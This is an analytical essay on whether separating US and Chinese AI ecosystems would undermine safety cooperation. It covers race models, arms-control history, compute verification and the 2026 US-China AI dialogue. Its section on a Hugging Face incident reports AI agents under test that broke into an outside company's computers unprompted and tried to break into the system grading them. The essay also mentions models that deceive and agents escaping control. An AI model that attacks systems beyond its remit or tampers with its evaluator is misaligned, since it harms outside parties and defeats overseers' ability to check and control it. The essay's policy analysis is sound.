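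The campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment suggests how countries might divide. From 2018, the United States urged other countries to keep Huawei out of their mobile networks. Australia and Japan did so early. Britain decided to allow the company a limited role, then reversed that decision in 2020, and Germany agreed only in 2024 to remove it from the core of its network. Many countries in Africa, the Gulf and Southeast Asia kept buying from Huawei. Those that refused could turn to Ericsson and Nokia, and most could afford to. The open bloc's best AI is stronger than China's, but the bloc has fewer cheap models that a poorer country can run on its own computers.

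A demand limited to the most sensitive chips and infrastructure would therefore probably keep the coalition together, while a demand to exclude all Chinese AI would probably shrink it. If the EU were among those that refused, the open bloc would lose its majority of world output. Washington could make members more likely to stay by promising them access to frontier models that it could not suspend overnight.

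Several decisions would test this judgment. If the State Department sent the letter and Kazakhstan left WAICO within a year, the threat would have worked on the country with the strongest reasons to resist it. Which chips go into the Ekibastuz complex would be better evidence than anything Kazakhstan signs, because it could leave WAICO and still build on Huawei's hardware. The most important test would be whether the EU signed the San Francisco Declaration, and whether it would still sign if Washington added a requirement to exclude Chinese models.

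## What separation does to coordination on AI safety

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO could protect its members from an AI system that escaped its makers' control. The American and Chinese governments both want to prevent such an escape, but a firewall could make it harder for them to work together on it.

Separation would leave each government knowing less about the other's laboratories. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI could test how well Kimi K3 attacked computer networks because Moonshot AI had published the model's weights. If Beijing's draft export rules had already stopped publication, the testers would have needed the company's cooperation or an intelligence agency's help. Chinese researchers who want to test Claude already have this problem, since Anthropic does not serve them. Laboratories would also learn less from each other's mistakes. If one side discovered that a training method made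 models deceptive, the other might still use it.

Controls also create grievances that can disrupt unrelated talks. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military channels with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to the island. Beijing could respond to a new chip restriction in the same way. Informal contacts might survive such a dispute, but only if researchers from the two countries still knew one another.

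Separation would also reduce each side's leverage. Washington could in principle offer chips in return for inspections, but the offer would be worth little once China made good chips of its own. Amodei's plan combines talks with unchanged export controls, so it leaves out the concession Beijing might value most.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

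A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster also rises by one point. The gain and the loss balance when s × e equals one half. Both teams therefore choose complete safety when enmity is 0.5, but when enmity is 1 they choose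 a safety of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader can take some precautions and still win. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The follower could overtake it only by taking so much risk that winning would no longer be worthwhile. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. If the enmity rises to 1, the risk rises to 70%.

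The table shows the average risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas. A higher µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| µ | Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

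Greater enmity usually makes the race more dangerous and never makes it safer. The race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that condition, because people did not know how hard the problem was. Today's laboratories constantly test their own models, so a firewall could at most hide their rivals' capabilities from them, which would move them from the last column to the one before it. That move raises the risk in the first row, makes no difference in the second, and lowers it in the other two.

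A firewall would probably change enmity as well. If it hid each side's capability and raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise from 42% to 67% when µ is 1, and from 23% to 33% when µ is 2. In these examples, the added enmity does more harm than the secrecy can prevent. A larger lead could make up for this, but only if it grew faster than enmity. For example, if a firewall doubled both the leader's advantage, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

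These percentages are not forecasts, because the model's teams choose only once, cannot make agreements, and never learn how to build safer AI without slowing down. The model also treats hostility and information as separate, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can reduce trust between teams. It mainly shows that a government should not assume that more openness always makes a race safer or that a longer lead is enough.

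An experiment with human players supports the concern about competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought larger immediate rewards, but players who chose it accumulated a personal risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers concluded that players' appetite for risk could not fully explain their unsafe choices, and that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered. However, unsafe choices in the game endangered only the player who made them, whereas an AI disaster could also harm the side that had been careful.

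### Arms control without trade

The Cold War is the best evidence that separated rivals can still cooperate on a shared danger. In 1963, when CoCom's embargo was in force and trade with the Soviet Union was well below 1% of American trade, the two governments set up a hotline and joined Britain in signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1972, an agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. A 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles. To check compliance, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah.

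The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to arms control even though entirely separate industries built their missiles, so arms control does not require a shared supply chain. But the two countries still kept some exchanges open. Their scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, and in 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. This history is therefore better evidence for a firewall that keeps some channels open for scientists and inspectors than for one that closes them all.

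Each side could also observe what the agreements limited. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where distant instruments could not reliably detect them. SALT limited launchers that satellites could count, and both governments promised not to hide them. Outsiders have much less to count when monitoring AI.

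Nuclear rivals also had more time than AI rivals might have. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. If a takeoff lasted two years, governments would need to have the channel and the inspection methods ready before it began.

### Whether a lead gives time for caution

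Amodei agrees that the race is dangerous, but he thinks a lead can make it safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people, carry out cyberattacks and act over long periods, so studying them is more useful. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if laboratories used the time to make AI follow human intentions.

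His plan would first place independent evaluators permanently inside the laboratories, with nearly the same access as employees, to check that each company was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

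The current lead is too short for this plan to work through American restraint alone. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety, or a quarter of it. A quarter of the six- or seven-month lead that ChinaTalk estimates today is about seven weeks. The year or two that Amodei now wants is longer than the whole lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

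However, if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories might slow down too. ChinaTalk argues that American laboratories could hold back new models for six months without losing much ground, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to learn from those models. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead more, but probably not eliminate it. An American government could therefore regulate its own laboratories without first making a deal with China.

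Chinese laboratories slow down when American ones do only because they follow American work closely, so a firewall would weaken this effect. If the United States stopped them from copying its work, its lead would grow once, but Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress. A later American slowdown would use up the lead month by month, with no matching delay in China. People who want both a firewall and a unilateral slowdown should therefore plan to use the extra months soon after gaining them.

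Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even that would not be enough. He expects that making superintelligent AI reliably safe would require many years of slower development, and he estimates that even perfect outward controls would probably leave China little more than a year behind, which is far too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China, and try to slow China's progress too.

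A longer lead would let a government be more careful, but the government would also have to want to slow down, and the lead alone would not persuade it to. After meeting Xi in September, Trump said that the United States was ahead "by at least a year", perhaps two, and was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a longer lead than any careful measurement supports, yet he treated it as a reason to keep going.

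A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described by The New Indian Express, suggests another way to get the follower to slow down. It models a race between two players and finds four possible outcomes:

- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses while the follower hurries to overtake it.

In the model, the follower stops exploiting the leader's pause if it comes to see losing control of AI as more harmful than it had thought. Reducing its supply of chips does not have this effect. If that is right, the United States should share evidence of AI's dangers with Chinese laboratories even as it tries to stay ahead of them. In the model, there is also less room for agreement when the winner expects a larger advantage, so Trump makes a deal harder when he says that "whoever wins AI, wins".

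This finding depends on the follower deciding rationally how much danger to accept. Amodei could reply that a government short of chips cannot race as fast, whatever it believes about the danger. Chip controls limit how quickly China can catch up, while evidence of danger could change whether it wants to.

### Safety work that rivals can share

Some AI safety research is riskier to share with a rival than other research. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui, Conor McGurk and colleagues ask whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They consider cooperation promising in research on verification, which would help each side check the other's claims, and in work on shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling risky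 systems.

A protocol can be useful without revealing how a model works. Without exchanging weights or training data, laboratories could agree on how long to test a model before release, when to stop an experiment, and whom to call if an AI agent attacks someone else's computers.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. Two laboratories can safely agree to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but if they exchanged the questions and the best answers, they might give each other a guide to making them. Similarly, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents, but it also makes the model a better product and a more dependable weapon.

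The United States faced this problem with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, without giving away the designs. They hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. AI laboratories could do much the same today by telling a rival that a safeguard had failed, and roughly why, without revealing the details of their own systems.

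Chinese institutions have shown some interest in the same dangers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China's standards agency, working with the Cyberspace Administration, has warned that AI might develop beyond human control. Kendra Schaefer says on Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that the obstacle is Beijing's refusal to accept that China's own progress is the problem, even though it takes AI risk seriously. Researchers could avoid that dispute by discussing failures that affect every laboratory, without first agreeing on who should lead.

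China Daily, the state newspaper, accused the American companies that supported pacing of trying to hold China back. It compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. China similarly denounced the 1963 test ban as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to protect their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the following year. A safety agreement that a small group makes without China could therefore give Beijing another reason not to join.

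### What a deal would require each side to reveal

The New Indian Express reports that Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third, modeled on SALT, is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. More ambitious agreements would require each side to reveal more.

A limit on computing power would be the easiest for governments to verify. Suppose they banned any training run above 10²⁶ operations, one of the thresholds in China's draft export rules. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit, and 100,000 would need about 29 days. Inspectors could therefore ignore small data centres at first and concentrate on large ones, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide.

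Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such a limit in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was processing. The developer would later give inspectors a training record that accounted for those fingerprints, and the inspectors could check it by repeating small parts of the training. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

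A system like this would require the United States and China to list their advanced chips, admit inspectors to large data centres, and let each other examine the equipment that recorded the fingerprints. They would have to show enough of a training run to prove what it was without handing over the finished model. Both sides would have to accept the same checks, because China is unlikely to admit American inspectors if Chinese experts cannot visit American data centres.

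Smuggling makes such a limit harder to verify. Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. If all those chips were as fast as the ones in the example above, someone who gathered them in one place could reach the limit in about three weeks. An amnesty might encourage owners to register their smuggled chips, but the United States would then have to tolerate chips it had tried to keep out of China.

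If China had a separate chip industry, American inspectors would have to trust recording equipment that Chinese engineers had designed, or examine it closely enough to find any tampering. Chinese officials, who already suspect American chips of containing back doors, would have the same worry about American equipment. The two countries could develop an inspection device together or ask a third country to make it. Either would be easier to arrange while engineers from both sides could still meet.

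A speed limit on self-improvement is much harder to check. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. An inspector inside the building could learn more from the records, but might also learn the laboratory's most valuable secrets. A laboratory could also stay within a limit on computing power and still speed up its research by finding better methods. According to the newspaper, Amodei accepts that developers might find ways around limits on inputs.

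The evaluators that Amodei wants in American laboratories could help develop the necessary verification methods. If independent experts with employee-like access could not tell whether a company was keeping to a speed limit, foreign inspectors with less access could not either. If the experts could tell, governments might ask them to report whether the company had complied without revealing technical details. China would still have to trust those experts, and American companies would have to trust whoever did the same job in Beijing.

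### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

During Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due by November, and to create a channel for discussing AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

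The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. Trump said he did not want to "open it up" while the United States was leading.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of AI. The dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These topics closely match the low-risk areas that Bucknall and colleagues recommend. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic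 stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This seems to go further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account was more general, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

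By the end of November, Amodei was praising the White House for setting up the hotline and encouraging more cooperation. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

The dialogue developed while both governments were tightening their controls. In September and October, Washington issued its advisory on distillation and its sanctions over the Google theft, and Beijing published its draft export rules. The two leaders still agreed to talk about safety, which is good evidence that selective controls and some cooperation can coexist.

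The September agreement on AI is weaker evidence about a complete firewall, because it was part of a larger package that included lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The United States also wanted more rare earths from China. Each government still had something to offer the other, and Bessent said the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple". Two fully separated AI ecosystems would give them fewer chances to make this kind of bargain.

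The agreements have also required very little of the two governments so far. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is useful if commanders follow it, but neither side has a practical way to inspect the other's weapons. No one knows how much further the talks might have gone without the chip controls. China Daily, which supported the planned dialogue, argued that treating AI as a contest with one winner makes the risks harder to manage. That may be true, though Beijing has its own reasons to want the controls lifted.

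### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being told to. Amodei describes a large group of agents that worked together, sacrificed individual members for the group's success, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own forecast, but the incident shows that agents at a leading laboratory could leave a test and attack an outside organisation.

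A firewall between the United States and China would not have prevented this attack. An American company's agents attacked a company that operates in the United States, over ordinary network connections within the same bloc. Export controls apply to what people sell or send abroad, and a ban on Chinese models would not have affected an American one. A country could reduce the danger by cutting its networks off from the rest of the world, but its own laboratories' agents would still be inside.

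Separation could worsen the consequences of an AI agent crossing the border. Suppose American AI agents broke into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident, a crime or a deliberate American attack. If they had no contact with OpenAI or the American government, they might assume the worst. With a working channel for reporting incidents, the Americans could admit the mistake, identify the agents and help shut them down.

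The channel would work only if both governments were willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Trivium podcast raises a similar concern about AI, that China might close itself off after a serious incident instead of sharing what had happened, as its handling of COVID-19 suggests. American companies also have reasons to delay admitting an incident, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers.

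More laboratories would create more chances for such a failure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. An American-Chinese agreement would cover the laboratories nearest to a takeoff today, but a firewall could encourage more countries to build their own systems to avoid depending on either bloc, and everyone else's safety might then depend on the least careful of these countries.

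### Tests of whether controls and cooperation can coexist

The two governments could test the incident channel before they need it. They could report an invented incident at an unexpected hour and measure how long the report took to reach an official with the power to act. A better test would then be whether they reported a real incident before its victims or journalists discovered it. If the channel worked during a new dispute over chips, separation would be less of an obstacle to cooperation than critics fear. The critics would be right if China stopped answering whenever Washington added a restriction, or if Washington ignored Chinese warnings.

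Verification also needs a practical trial. Each government could rent a data centre in a country that both trusted and run several ordinary AI jobs there, with one forbidden training run hidden among them. The other side's inspectors would try to find it, first from electricity use and chip records, and then with more access. If the electricity and chip records were enough, even rivals with separate chips and software could verify an agreement. If inspectors had to see the weights or the code, a deal would require much more trust than the two countries have now.

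Researchers could also check whether a lead makes laboratories more careful. Embedded evaluators could record how long each company tested a model between the end of its training and its first use, including use inside the company, and researchers could compare those times with the measured American lead. Amodei's case for keeping China behind would be stronger if companies spent longer on testing as the lead grew. If testing times stayed the same or fell, companies would not be using the extra time the controls gave them for safety.
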